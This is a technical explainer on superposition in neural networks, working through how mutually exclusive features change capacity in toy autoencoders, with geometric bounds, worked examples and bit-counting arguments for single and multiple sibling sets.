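# How much capacity neural networks gain from mutually exclusive concepts

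## Features, superposition and what it means for concepts to exclude each other

Each layer of a neural network represents the input as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The length of this list is the layer's number of dimensions, which is several hundred in a small language model and several thousand in a larger one. Researchers usually describe what these vectors encode in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the dog in a picture being a beagle. The usual working hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in the activation space, and that an activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A later layer can estimate a feature's strength with a linear readout, which takes the dot product of the activation vector and that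 feature's direction.

A space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles to one another, and text and images have far more than m properties worth representing. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so some of their directions have to overlap. This overlap causes interference, in which an active feature disturbs the readout of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

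Some features never occur together. A dog cannot be both a purebred beagle and a purebred poodle, and a word in a sentence cannot be both "the" and another word. Such features should be able to share dimensions with less interference than features that can occur together, because they can't interfere by being active at the same time. It is less clear how much a network gains from this, since rare features are seldom active together even when they aren't mutually exclusive.

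### The toy autoencoder

Much of the theory of superposition rests on one very small network, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained on made-up data. Its input x is a list of n feature values. A matrix W compresses them into m dimensions, fewer than n, giving h = Wx, and column w_i of the matrix is the direction of feature i. The same matrix, transposed, expands h back to n values. The network then adds a bias b and applies a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

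x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared error between x' and x, weighted by each feature's importance. Before the ReLU, the value for feature i is the signal, |w_i|² x_i, plus the interference, which is the sum of (w_i·w_j) x_j over all other features j, plus the bias b_i.

The experimenters generate the data themselves, so they know the true features, which nobody does for a real language model. Elhage and colleagues list three assumptions about these features: they are sparse (each is absent most of the time), they outnumber the dimensions, and they differ in importance. The features are also assumed to be independent, since each is sampled separately, with probability S of being zero and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues also train a few networks on features that depend on each other, but most later work kept to the standard,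 independent case. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, object that realistic features are neither sparse nor uncorrelated in this way.

A network with a ReLU can store features in superposition if they are sparse and independent. In one experiment with five features and two dimensions, no two features exclude each other. When the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never does better by representing more features than it has dimensions.

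### How much of a dimension a feature takes up

For the share of the space that one feature occupies, Elhage and colleagues define its feature dimensionality, which in its most convenient form is

D_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

The denominator sums over all features, including i, so it contains the numerator and D_i cannot exceed 1. A feature at right angles to all others has D_i = 1. Two features of equal length in opposite directions, called an antipodal pair, each have D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have dot products of −1/2, so each has D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. A feature that the network ignores counts as 0.

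These fractions behave like shares of a budget. Two halves fill one dimension and three two-thirds fill two, and in general the total cannot exceed m. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, proved this, and Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a shorter proof. Let F be the matrix Σ_j w_j w_jᵀ. The denominator of D_i is then w_iᵀFw_i. Suppose that the directions span the whole space, so that F has an inverse. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that

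|w_i|⁴ ≤ (w_iᵀFw_i)(w_iᵀF⁻¹w_i)

and dividing by the denominator leaves D_i ≤ w_iᵀF⁻¹w_i. Added up over all features, the right-hand side is the trace of F⁻¹F, the m-by-m identity matrix, and that trace is m. If the directions span fewer than m dimensions, the limit is the number they do span. Trained toy autoencoders use nearly all of the budget: in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, Ivanov and colleagues found totals close to m throughout.

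The proof uses only the feature directions, not the data, so exclusive features are subject to the same limit as independent ones. A hundred features in ten dimensions get at most a tenth of a dimension each on average, whatever their statistics. If exclusivity helps, it does so by making that tenth of a dimension more useful. D_i cannot show this because it depends only on geometry. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that D_i specifies neither a decoder nor an accuracy.

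### Alternating and simultaneous interference

Whether a small share of a dimension is enough depends on the problems that overlapping directions cause. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of how language models spread features over their neurons, distinguishes two such problems. For example, two binary features A and B (each either on or off) might have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.3.

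| Active features | Linear readout of A | After subtracting 0.3 and applying a ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0.7 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Alternating interference arises when one feature is on and the network has to detect that the other is off. Here it is the 0.3 in the "B only" row, which is easy to remove. Subtracting 0.3 reduces it to zero, and slightly larger weights can bring the 0.7 for A back up to 1.

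Simultaneous interference arises when both features are on and the network has to read both correctly. The same larger weights turn the last row into 1.43, so A appears at almost one and a half times its true strength. A ReLU can't correct this, because it maps all values below its threshold to zero but keeps different values above it different. If the dot product is −0.3 instead, B alone gives −0.3, which the ReLU removes without any subtraction. Elhage and colleagues call such negative interference free as long as only one feature is active. With both active, A comes out at 0.7 instead of 1.

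If the two features are independent and each is active on a fraction p of inputs, alternating interference can occur when exactly one is active, which has probability 2p(1−p), or roughly 2p when p is small. Simultaneous interference requires both to be active, which has probability p². For p = 0.01, that is 198 inputs in 10,000 compared with one. The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p, because the network loses little by ignoring a feature that is rarely active. As features become rarer, alternating interference therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the benefit, while simultaneous interference shrinks faster. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* concludes from this that simultaneous interference is the main factor in whether a network uses superposition, and that it stops mattering for uncorrelated features that are rare enough.

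Exclusivity sets the p² term to zero but does not reduce alternating interference, which becomes slightly more frequent (2p instead of 2p(1−p)). For binary features, a threshold removes this remaining interference. Graded features, whose strength varies when they are active, are harder to separate. In the example above, a readout of 0.3 could mean that A is weakly active or that B is fully active, and knowing that the two never co-occur does not tell us which. The evidence on how much this matters is unclear. Toy networks tend to fit no more than about five graded features into two dimensions, while networks that memorize binary items have fitted many more. But *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* notes that the memorized items were also mutually exclusive, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of being binary from the effect of being exclusive.

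### Siblings, exclusivity and anticorrelation

Three terms are easy to run together here. A sibling set is the set of concepts directly under one parent in a hierarchy, such as the breeds under "dog". Features are mutually exclusive if at most one of them is active on any input. They are anticorrelated if they occur together less often than independent features of the same frequencies would, and exclusivity is the extreme case. (The "anticorrelated feature sets" in *Toy Models of Superposition* are exclusive in this sense: the whole set is zero with probability S, and otherwise one randomly chosen member is active.)

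Whether concepts are siblings depends on their meaning, whereas whether they are exclusive or anticorrelated depends on the data, so either can occur without the other. The phrases "social security" and "prime factors" are exclusive because they cannot both end at the same word, but no sensible hierarchy puts them under one parent. Marine biology and abstract algebra, an example from Ivanov and colleagues, are unrelated topics that almost never share a text, so they are anticorrelated without being strictly exclusive. Ivanov and colleagues also distinguish sharing a subspace merely to save space from sharing that reflects a relation between the concepts, such as the cyclic order of the days of the week. Siblings are related almost by definition, so a network that stores them in a common subspace may be doing so for either reason.

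For two exclusive binary features the size of the anticorrelation follows from p alone. Their product is always zero, so their covariance is 0 − p². Each has variance p(1−p). The correlation is therefore

−p² / (p(1−p)) = −p/(1−p)

Two equally common exclusive features can each have a frequency of at most p = 0.5. At that frequency their correlation is −1, because exactly one of them is always on. The correlation is −0.33 at p = 0.25, −0.11 at p = 0.1 and about −0.01 at p = 0.01, so two rare exclusive features are very nearly uncorrelated. Independent features of frequency 0.01 would coincide on average once in 10,000 inputs, so ruling out independence at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 inputs without a single coincidence.

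The correlation formula, without its minus sign, also gives the amount a pair of features gains from exclusivity. Shi and colleagues work through two independent binary features, each active with probability p, stored as an antipodal pair in one dimension, so that h = x₁ − x₂, with ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) as the readouts. Errors occur only when both features are active, because then h = 0 and both readouts are zero. The mean squared error per feature is p², and dividing by the variance p(1−p) gives the unexplained fraction, p/(1−p). Exclusivity removes this error completely, so the gain is all of the variance at p = 0.5 and about 1% of it at p = 0.01.

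A linear readout benefits even less from exclusivity. When the two features are independent, the best linear estimate of x₁ from h explains half the variance of x₁, however rare the features are. When they are exclusive, it explains a fraction 1/(2(1−p)), which is all of the variance at p = 0.5 and 50.5% at p = 0.01.

A statistic computed pair by pair can miss almost all of the exclusion within a large group of concepts. For example, if a hundred dog breeds were each present on 1% of inputs, independently of each other, two or more would be active on 26% of inputs. If exactly one breed is always active instead, two are never active together, yet the correlation between any pair is only −0.01. Across all 4,950 pairs, these small correlations cancel all variation in the number of active breeds.

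In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) suggest that exclusivity may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. They picture a network's features as divided into independent groups, each with at most one active feature at a time. They expect such groups to be common because many things a network tracks take one value at a time, such as the previous word, the subject of a sentence, or the sum of two digits. Their argument is weak for two rare features taken alone, because sparsity already provides nearly all the benefit that exclusivity could. It is much stronger for frequent features and for large groups in which some member is usually active.

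Whether features exclude each other also depends on the unit of text one counts. Each position in a text holds one token (a word or a piece of a word), so "this token is *beagle*" and "this token is *poodle*" are never both true. But a document about dogs probably mentions both breeds, which can make siblings positively correlated. Prieto and colleagues, for instance, count words in blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs, where month names often appear together. In a language model, the activation vector at one position can encode both the current token and earlier text. "The current token names a beagle" and "the text so far has mentioned a beagle" are different features, and only the first excludes its siblings.

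### Three meanings of "capacity"

The gain from exclusivity depends heavily on the meaning of capacity. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that are called capacity or appear in discussions of it. One is feature dimensionality, which Scherlis and colleagues call capacity. It is a budget that data cannot change, so it cannot measure the gain, but three other meanings of capacity can.

Capacity for exact recovery is the number of features that a given kind of decoder can read without error on every input that can occur. By this standard, exclusivity determines whether the antipodal code can store two binary features in one dimension, however rare they are. Independent features can both be active, which gives the same h = 0 as when neither is. The definition has to specify the kind of decoder because an unrestricted one could read two independent binary features from h = x₁ + 2x₂,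 which takes a different value for each of the four combinations.

To measure capacity within a tolerance, Prieto and colleagues count a feature as recovered if a decoder explains at least a fraction 1 − ε of its variance. The independent antipodal pair passes this test when the frequency p is at most ε/(1+ε), or about 0.048 for a tolerance of 5%. Exclusivity therefore increases the count for such a pair only above that frequency, where the pair would otherwise fail.

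*The Ball and the Box* (2026) fixes a layer's width and the number of features active at once, then examines the largest set of features that still meets a recovery criterion. When the width is large enough relative to the number of active features, the size of this set grows exponentially. The criterion and the bias both change the constant in the exponent, so choices that look minor can greatly change the number of features. For layers that detect conjunctions of features, setting the bias at the midpoint reduces the maximum to the fourth root of what is otherwise possible, so a million features become about 32.

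Finally, information content is measured in bits. The number of dimensions alone does not limit it, since a single number of unlimited precision can encode anything. If each of m coordinates lies between −R and R and a decoder can tell apart only values at least δ apart, the vector can hold at most m·log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. Exclusivity does not change this limit, but it reduces the number of bits needed. A hundred independent features of frequency 0.01 carry about 8.1 bits per input, while a hundred equally likely features, exactly one of which is always active, carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6. Exclusive features take less space partly because they carry less information, so a network that fits more of them into the same space has not necessarily stored more information.

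## Theory for one set of siblings, of which only one is active at a time

The effect of exclusivity is easiest to calculate for a single sibling set. Suppose the toy autoencoder has to store n features in m dimensions, and at most one of them is active on any input. If the features are graded, it can recover up to 2m perfectly, compared with m if any two can be active together. If they are binary, two dimensions can hold any number of them, although the weights soon become too large to be practical.

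### Graded features: from m to 2m

Suppose only feature i is active, with a strength t that can take any value between 0 and 1. Output i is then ReLU(|w_i|² t + b_i), which must equal t. For positive t, |w_i|² t + b_i must therefore equal t, which holds at every strength only if |w_i|² = 1 and b_i = 0. Every other output j must be zero. With no bias, output j is ReLU((w_i·w_j) t), which is zero only if w_i·w_j ≤ 0. Perfect recovery therefore requires directions of length 1 that are at least 90 degrees apart.

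If features i and j can also be active together, with strengths t and s, output i becomes ReLU(t + (w_i·w_j) s). This equals t only if w_i·w_j = 0, so even one such input, however rare, requires the two directions to be at right angles. If every pair can be active together, all the directions must be at right angles to each other, and only m of them fit.

In 1955, Rankin proved in *The Closest Packing of Spherical Caps in n Dimensions* that at most 2m directions fit in m dimensions if every pair must be at least 90 degrees apart. In a plane, for example, the four points of the compass fit. With five directions, the five angles between neighbors would add up to 360 degrees, so at least one would be 72 degrees or less.

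*Perron and Frobenius meet Carathéodory* (Naszódi and Polyanskii, 2019) gives a short proof. It starts with n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, where n > m and no two of the vectors have a positive dot product. Let G be the n-by-n matrix of their dot products, and let H = I − G. The diagonal of H is zero, and its other entries are zero or positive. A matrix of dot products has no negative eigenvalues, so no eigenvalue of H is above 1. Because the vectors lie in m dimensions, at least n − m eigenvalues of G are 0, so at least n − m eigenvalues of H are 1.

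That leaves m eigenvalues of H. By a theorem of Frobenius, a matrix without negative entries has no eigenvalue larger in absolute value than its largest positive one, so none of these m can be below −1. All n eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is 0, so the remaining m add up to −(n − m). Since none of them is below −1, their sum is at least −m. Hence n − m ≤ m, and n ≤ 2m.

Rankin's argument also shows that the only arrangement that reaches 2m is m antipodal pairs on m perpendicular axes. If every angle must exceed 90 degrees, even slightly, the maximum drops to m + 1.

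### Pairs, triangles and simplices

In the arrangement of antipodal pairs, each feature takes up half a dimension. The other natural arrangement is a regular simplex, whose corners are all equally far apart: a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three, and so on. The k directions from its center to its corners span k − 1 dimensions, and any two of them have a dot product of −1/(k − 1). The formula for feature dimensionality then gives

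D = 1 / (1 + (k − 1)/(k − 1)²) = (k − 1)/k

| Siblings | Dot product of any two | Dimensions used | Dimensions per feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (antipodal pair) | −1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 (triangle) | −1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 (tetrahedron) | −1/3 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 10 | −1/9 | 9 | 9/10 |
| 100 | −1/99 | 99 | 99/100 |

A simplex uses one dimension fewer than perpendicular directions, whatever the number of siblings. Subtracting the average of the siblings' perpendicular directions from each one, then rescaling to length 1, produces the simplex. This removes the dimension along the average. All siblings have the same component along that dimension, so it could only have encoded that some sibling is active, not which one.

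A hundred siblings need 99 dimensions as a simplex but only 50 as antipodal pairs. The extra 49 dimensions increase the distance between the closest directions only from 1.414 to 1.421. So finding a large sibling set arranged as a simplex in a language model would be evidence of only a very small saving in dimensions.

Ivanov and colleagues combine a triangle and a pair in an example about games of chance, which they construct by hand. It has five features in three dimensions:

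- rock (1/2, √3/2, 0), paper (1/2, −√3/2, 0) and scissors (−1, 0, 0)
- heads (0, 0, 1) and tails (0, 0, −1)

The hand signs form a triangle in a plane, and the coin faces lie on the axis perpendicular to it, so a hand sign and a coin face can be active together without interfering. For example, paper at strength 0.6 and heads at strength 0.9 give h = (0.3, −0.52, 0.9). The five dot products, in the order above, are −0.3, 0.6, −0.3, 0.9 and −0.9. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves the original strengths, 0.6 and 0.9. The shares add up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, so the five features use the whole space.

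Ivanov and colleagues attribute the triangle to the fact that each hand sign beats one of the others, but exclusivity alone would allow the same shape. The plane has room for a fourth exclusive sign if all four move to the corners of a square, so the triangle is not the tightest possible arrangement.

### More than 2m graded features

A network can still represent more than 2m exclusive graded features, but with some error. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for the toy autoencoder's average squared error when exactly one feature is active, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In two dimensions, the solution with four directions is a square formed by vectors of length 1, with no bias, as the algebra above requires. This solution has no error when there are four features.

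With six features, some error is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues list an error of 0.0687 for a pentagon that ignores one feature, or 0.0618 if it outputs a small constant for that feature instead of zero. A hexagon that represents all six has an error of 0.0482. By their formula, a square that recovers four features perfectly and ignores the other two has an error of 0.0972, even with the best constants for the ignored pair. The six features have a total variance of 0.2917, so the square loses a third of it and the hexagon about 17%.

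The hexagon achieves this by recovering every feature imperfectly. Minimizing the formula for this shape gives a squared length of about 1.7 and biases of about −0.6. A feature at full strength comes out at 1.1 and adds a false 0.25 to each of its two neighbors, while any feature weaker than about 0.35 disappears. The limit of 2m is therefore the point at which errors begin, and training to minimize average error can favor going past it.

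### Binary features: any number on a circle

Binary features need correct recovery only at full strength, which leaves the biases free to remove interference. In an appendix, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses this freedom to fit any number n of exclusive binary features into two dimensions. The construction spaces the n directions evenly around a circle of radius α, so that

w_i·w_j = α² cos(2π|i − j|/n)

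The output for the active feature has to be 1, so α² + b = 1. The outputs for all the others have to be 0. The nearest neighbors on the circle overlap most with the active feature, so it is enough that α² cos(2π/n) + b ≤ 0. On the smallest circle that works, this last expression is exactly 0, and subtracting it from the first equation gives

α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −cos(2π/n)/(1 − cos(2π/n))

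For six features, this means α² = 2 and b = −1. The active feature's output is 2 − 1 = 1 and its neighbors' outputs are 1 − 1 = 0. The other three outputs are −2, −2 and −3 before the ReLU and 0 after it.

The construction works because each point on the circle is a corner of a polygon, and a straight line can separate any corner from all the others. On a line, only the two endpoints can be separated this way, so one dimension holds only two features.

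This result requires that the features be binary and that only one be active at a time. If two binary features could be active together, the output for one of them would be 1 + w_i·w_j, which is correct only if their directions are perpendicular, so the maximum number of features would again be m. If the features were graded, the output for a feature of strength t would be 1 − α²(1 − t), or zero if this is negative. With 12 features on the circle, the output would be zero for any feature below 87% of full strength. With 100 features, this threshold would rise to 99.8%.

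A larger n requires a larger circle. For large n the squared radius is close to n²/(2π²), so doubling the number of features quadruples the squared radius.

| Features n | Squared radius α² | Radius α | Bias b | Margin 1/α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 7.46 | 2.73 | −6.46 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 507 | 22.5 | −506 | 0.044 |
| 50,000 | 1.27 × 10⁸ | 11,254 | −1.27 × 10⁸ | 0.00009 |

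The margin in the last column determines how much noise the code can tolerate. Neighboring points on the circle are always √2 apart, the same distance as two perpendicular unit vectors, because the circle grows with n. But the readout for feature i measures only how far the activation vector extends in the direction of w_i, and in that direction the active point is ahead of its neighbors by just 1/α. A disturbance of half the margin changes the output from 1 to 1/2. With 100 features, half the margin is 0.022, about a thousandth of the activation vector's length. With 50,000 features, roughly the vocabulary of a small language model, it is about four billionths of the vector's length.

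Rounding error alone is larger than that. In the common 32-bit number format, consecutive values near 1.27 × 10⁸ are 8 apart, so a computer that adds the bias to the dot product cannot reliably get 0 or 1. A decoder that picks the largest of all n dot products is much less sensitive. It makes no mistake until the disturbance reaches half the distance between neighbors, which is about 0.71 for any n. For 50,000 features, that is still only 0.006% of the vector's length.

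*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses the construction to argue that large weights with negative biases are suggestive evidence of superposition, in connection with neurons that respond to word pairs. The appendix measures this by the product of the bias and the weight length. However, its printed formula for the product, cos(2π/n)/(cos(2π/n) − 1), is the bias alone. Multiplying by α gives the correct value:

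bα = −cos(2π/n) / (1 − cos(2π/n))^(3/2)

This is −17.7 for 12 features and about −11,400 for 100. Like the printed expression, it falls steadily as n increases, so the mistake does not affect the argument.

### Using more dimensions to keep the weights small

With more than two dimensions, binary features no longer need such large weights. Suppose all directions have squared length R. The active feature's output is 1 if b = 1 − R, and the other outputs are 0 if w_i·w_j ≤ R − 1. The cosine of the angle between any two directions can therefore be at most 1 − 1/R.

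For R = 1 the smallest allowed angle is 90 degrees, which gives the limit of 2m again. For R = 2 it is 60 degrees. The largest number of directions at least 60 degrees apart is called the kissing number, because it is also the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size (Balla, 2023, *Small codes*). It is 6 in two dimensions, 12 in three, 240 in eight and 196,560 in 24.

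A toy autoencoder with 24 dimensions, directions of length √2 and biases of −1 could thus recover 196,560 exclusive binary features without error. The maximum would be 48 if the features were exclusive but graded, and 24 if any two could be active together. Exclusivity can therefore greatly increase the number of binary features that a network can recover exactly, even with modest weights. These figures assume the best possible arrangement of directions, which training might not find.

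### Separate directions for writing and reading

The limit of 2m for graded features also depends on the toy autoencoder using the same matrix to compress the features and to read them. Most networks use separate weights. Let r_i be the direction that reads feature i and w_i the direction that writes it. Perfect recovery of exclusive graded features then requires zero biases, r_i·w_i = 1, and r_i·w_j ≤ 0 for every j ≠ i.

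In two dimensions this freedom does not help. Each reading direction must define a half-plane that contains only one writing direction, so the two neighbors of each writing direction must be at least 180 degrees apart, measured across it. These angles add up to 720 degrees, so at most four features fit.

In three dimensions, however, the limit disappears. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) proves that for any n ≥ 4, an n × n matrix of rank 3 can have positive entries on its diagonal and negative entries everywhere else. Its entries are the dot products between n reading directions and n writing directions in three dimensions. Rescaling each reading direction turns the diagonal entries into 1, which satisfies all the conditions for graded features.

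The circle leads to an explicit example. Let θ_i be the angle of feature i on the circle, let c = cos(2π/n), and take

w_i = (cos θ_i, sin θ_i, 1) and r_i = (cos θ_i, sin θ_i, −c)/(1 − c)

Then r_i·w_j = (cos(θ_i − θ_j) − c)/(1 − c). This is 1 for the active feature, 0 for its neighbors and negative for the rest. The third coordinate replaces the bias. It is proportional to the feature's strength, so the threshold is lower for a weakly active feature, which a fixed bias would delete.

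*Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2023) studies classifiers that can attach several labels to one input. It proves that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to switch on any k of n labels and no others. For k = 1 that is three dimensions, the same number as above, reached with a different proof. The result covers only whether a label is on or off, and it assumes that an earlier part of the network can produce any activation vector.

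Noise is also a problem here. Grivas and colleagues observe that when labels greatly outnumber dimensions, most regions that correspond to a combination of labels become tiny, and they define a stricter condition that requires a combination to survive any disturbance up to a given size. In the example above with 100 features, the writing directions have length √2 but the reading directions have length about 716, so a disturbance of 0.001 along a reading direction changes the output by about 0.7.

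### Small errors with weights of bounded size

A more practical requirement is that all directions have length 1 and no readout is wrong by more than some ε, since perfect recovery and unlimited weights are unrealistic.

If ε is very small, the factor of two for graded features survives almost unchanged. Take the toy autoencoder with no bias. If features can co-occur, overlaps of either sign cause errors, so every dot product has to lie between −ε and ε. An inequality that Balla uses then gives

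n² ≤ m(n + ε²n(n − 1))

For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the earlier bound allows at most 1,001 features. If the features are exclusive, the ReLU removes negative overlaps, so only positive ones have to stay below ε. For this case, Balla proves a new bound, which allows at most 2,096 features with the same m and ε.

More generally, Balla shows that the maximum for exclusive features stays close to 2m as long as ε is far below m^(−2/3), which is 0.01 for 1,000 dimensions. This threshold cannot be improved, because a known construction provides on the order of m^(4/3) directions when ε is on the order of m^(−2/3).

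If ε is a fixed number such as 0.1, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard argument with random directions, in which each of the m coordinates is 1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. The dot product of two such directions is an average of m random signs, and the probability that its size exceeds ε is at most 2exp(−mε²/2). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds ε is below n² exp(−mε²/2). Once this is 1 or less, some choice of signs must work for all pairs at once, which happens when

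m ≥ 4 ln n / ε²

For ε = 0.1, this guarantees room for 50,000 exclusive features in about 4,330 dimensions and for a million in about 5,530. Each doubling of n adds 277 dimensions to the number needed for this guarantee, and halving ε quadruples that number.

For a linear readout without a ReLU, these numbers are close to the best possible. Garg and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem by Alon about n × n matrices with ones on the diagonal and entries smaller than ε elsewhere. The rank of such a matrix must be at least a constant times ln n/(ε² ln(1/ε)) when ε is between 1/√n and 1/2. The theorem applies to the matrix of dot products between reading and writing directions, so the bound holds even if the reading and writing weights differ. The number of dimensions needed is therefore on the order of log n/ε², up to a factor of ln(1/ε).

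In this regime, exclusivity adds less capacity than the exact limits suggest. Random directions have small overlaps of both signs, so they also work for features that occasionally occur together. Inactive features can't be confused with each other, and when two features are active, their errors add, so the worst error is about 2ε instead of ε. Garg and colleagues show that the required number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, so a set with only one active member needs the fewest dimensions.

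The unlimited codes in two and three dimensions depend much more directly on exclusivity. Their very large negative overlaps would wipe out an active feature's output if a second feature could be active at the same time. Garg and colleagues prove that when several binary features can be active together, the number of dimensions must still grow with log n, even with a bias and an activation function.

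## Theory for many sibling sets and whole hierarchies at once

An activation vector usually has to hold many sibling sets at once. At one position in a text, for example, it may encode the current token, the previous token, the language and the topic. The gain from exclusivity then depends on how many sets are active on one input and how the network reads them. A decoder that can search through combinations of features gains at most 1.44 bits per set. Linear readouts that must work on every input can gain much more, but only if most of the sets are active most of the time.

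### How many bits exclusivity saves

Suppose a sibling set has b equally common members, exactly one of which is active at any time. (From here on, b is the number of siblings, not the bias.) The set carries log₂ b bits. In contrast, b independent features with the same frequency, 1/b, would carry b·H(1/b) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of one on-off feature.

| Siblings b | Bits if exactly one is active | Bits if independent | Saving |
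| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 4.69 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 8.08 | 1.44 |
| 50,000 | 15.61 | 17.05 | 1.44 |

The saving never exceeds log₂ e, or about 1.44 bits, even if some siblings are more common than others. If sibling i has frequency p_i, the exclusive set carries Σ p_i log₂(1/p_i) bits and the independent features carry Σ H(p_i). The difference is

Σ (1 − p_i) log₂(1/(1 − p_i))

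Each term is at most p_i log₂ e, and the frequencies add up to 1.

A result from communication engineering helps show what this means for the number of features. In *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size*, Barron and Joseph (2010) study a way of sending messages over a noisy channel. The sender has k lists of b vectors each, picks one vector from each list and transmits their sum, which allows b^k different messages. If the sender could pick any k of the kb vectors instead, there would be about (eb)^k messages. So without the lists, the sender could get the same number of messages from a set of vectors about e ≈ 2.7 times smaller.

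Exclusive sets also allow up to 2.7 times as many features for a given number of bits. With ten sets of 100 features, the factor is 2.2. Choosing one feature from each set gives 10²⁰ combinations from 1,000 features, while choosing any ten features without exclusive sets gives as many combinations from only 457.

Larger sets also hold more features per bit. A total of 20 bits can come from twenty sets of two siblings (40 features), two sets of 1,024 (2,048 features) or one set of 1,048,576.

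The saving almost disappears if a set is usually inactive. For a large set that is active on a small fraction q of inputs, the saving is about 0.72q² bits. A set of 100 siblings saves 0.007 bits out of 1.14 if it is active on 10% of inputs, and 0.00007 bits out of 0.147 if it is active on 1%.

### Linear readout when any features can be active together

The number of bits does not indicate whether a network can access the information. The usual comparison is with n features of which any k or fewer can be active at once.

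With no restriction on the decoder, on the order of k·log(n/k) dimensions are enough for exact recovery. This is a classic result of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the activation vector, the standard decoder looks for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This requires solving an optimization problem for each input, whereas a neuron in the next layer only takes one dot product, adds a bias and applies its activation function.

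Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are needed to read out n features linearly. Each feature is read along one fixed direction, and the readout must be within ε of the feature's true value on every input with at most k active features. They prove that on the order of k²·log n dimensions are enough, and that at least on the order of k²·log(n/k)/log k are necessary.

The first half follows from the random directions described above for a single set. With k active features, up to k overlaps can add up, so each overlap has to stay below ε/k instead of ε. This multiplies the earlier guarantee by k²:

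m ≥ 4k² ln n / ε²

The second half is harder, because the reading directions r_i may differ from the writing directions w_i. The proof assumes that m is too small and constructs an input on which some readout fails:

1. The dot products r_i·w_j form an n-by-n matrix. Its rank is at most m, and its diagonal entries are close to 1.
2. By Alon's theorem, such a matrix can't have a low rank if all its other entries are small. The same applies to any smaller matrix made from a subset of the features. If m is too small, every group of n/(4k + 1) features therefore contains a pair with an overlap above ε/k.
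3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, turns this into a count. If every group of r points contains two that are joined by a line, there must be at least n²/(2r) − n/2 lines. For r = n/(4k + 1), that is 2kn lines, so at least one of the n readouts overlaps by more than ε/k with 2k other features.
4. At least k of these 2k overlaps have the same sign. If exactly those k features are active at full strength, their interference adds up to more than ε.

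Garg and colleagues prove that this bound also holds for binary features, where each readout only has to detect whether its feature is on, provided that k is below √n. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't change the bound, because they can't separate two inputs that the dot product puts in the wrong order.

### What exclusivity changes

Step 4 needs an input on which a particular group of k features is active. Exclusivity can make that input impossible.

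Consider k sibling sets of b members each, all of them always active, so that n = kb. The network can give each set its own subspace at right angles to the others, an arrangement that Huang and Hahn also find in small trained networks. Different sets then don't interfere at all. Within a subspace only one feature is active, so about 4 ln b/ε² dimensions are enough for each set, and

m ≥ 4k ln b / ε²

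is enough for all of them. The large overlaps of step 3 may still exist, but they are all between siblings, and at most one sibling contributes at a time.

The number of dimensions is now on the order of k·log b. Since b = n/k, this equals k·log(n/k), the number that compressed sensing gives for an unrestricted decoder and arbitrary combinations. Exclusivity thus lets linear readouts work in about as many dimensions as a far more powerful decoder would need without it.

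For example, suppose a network stores the identities of ten neighboring tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, with ε = 0.25. These are ten sets with 500,000 features in total. Separate subspaces guarantee this accuracy in about 6,930 dimensions. If any ten of the 500,000 features could be active, the guarantee from random directions would require about 84,000. (Both figures are upper limits, and a better arrangement might need fewer.)

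The result is very different if there are many sets (N) and any few of them (k) can be active at once. If we take one feature from each set, no two of these N features are siblings, so any k of them can be active together and the lower bound applies in full. Linear readouts therefore need at least on the order of k²·log(N/k)/log k dimensions, however strictly siblings exclude each other. Separate subspaces no longer help either, because giving each of the N sets its own subspace takes on the order of N·log b dimensions.

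When there are fewer than about k² sets, where k is the number of active sets, separate subspaces use fewer dimensions than a code for arbitrary combinations. Above that threshold, exclusivity can reduce the number of dimensions only by logarithmic factors. With ten active sets, the threshold is roughly a hundred sets.

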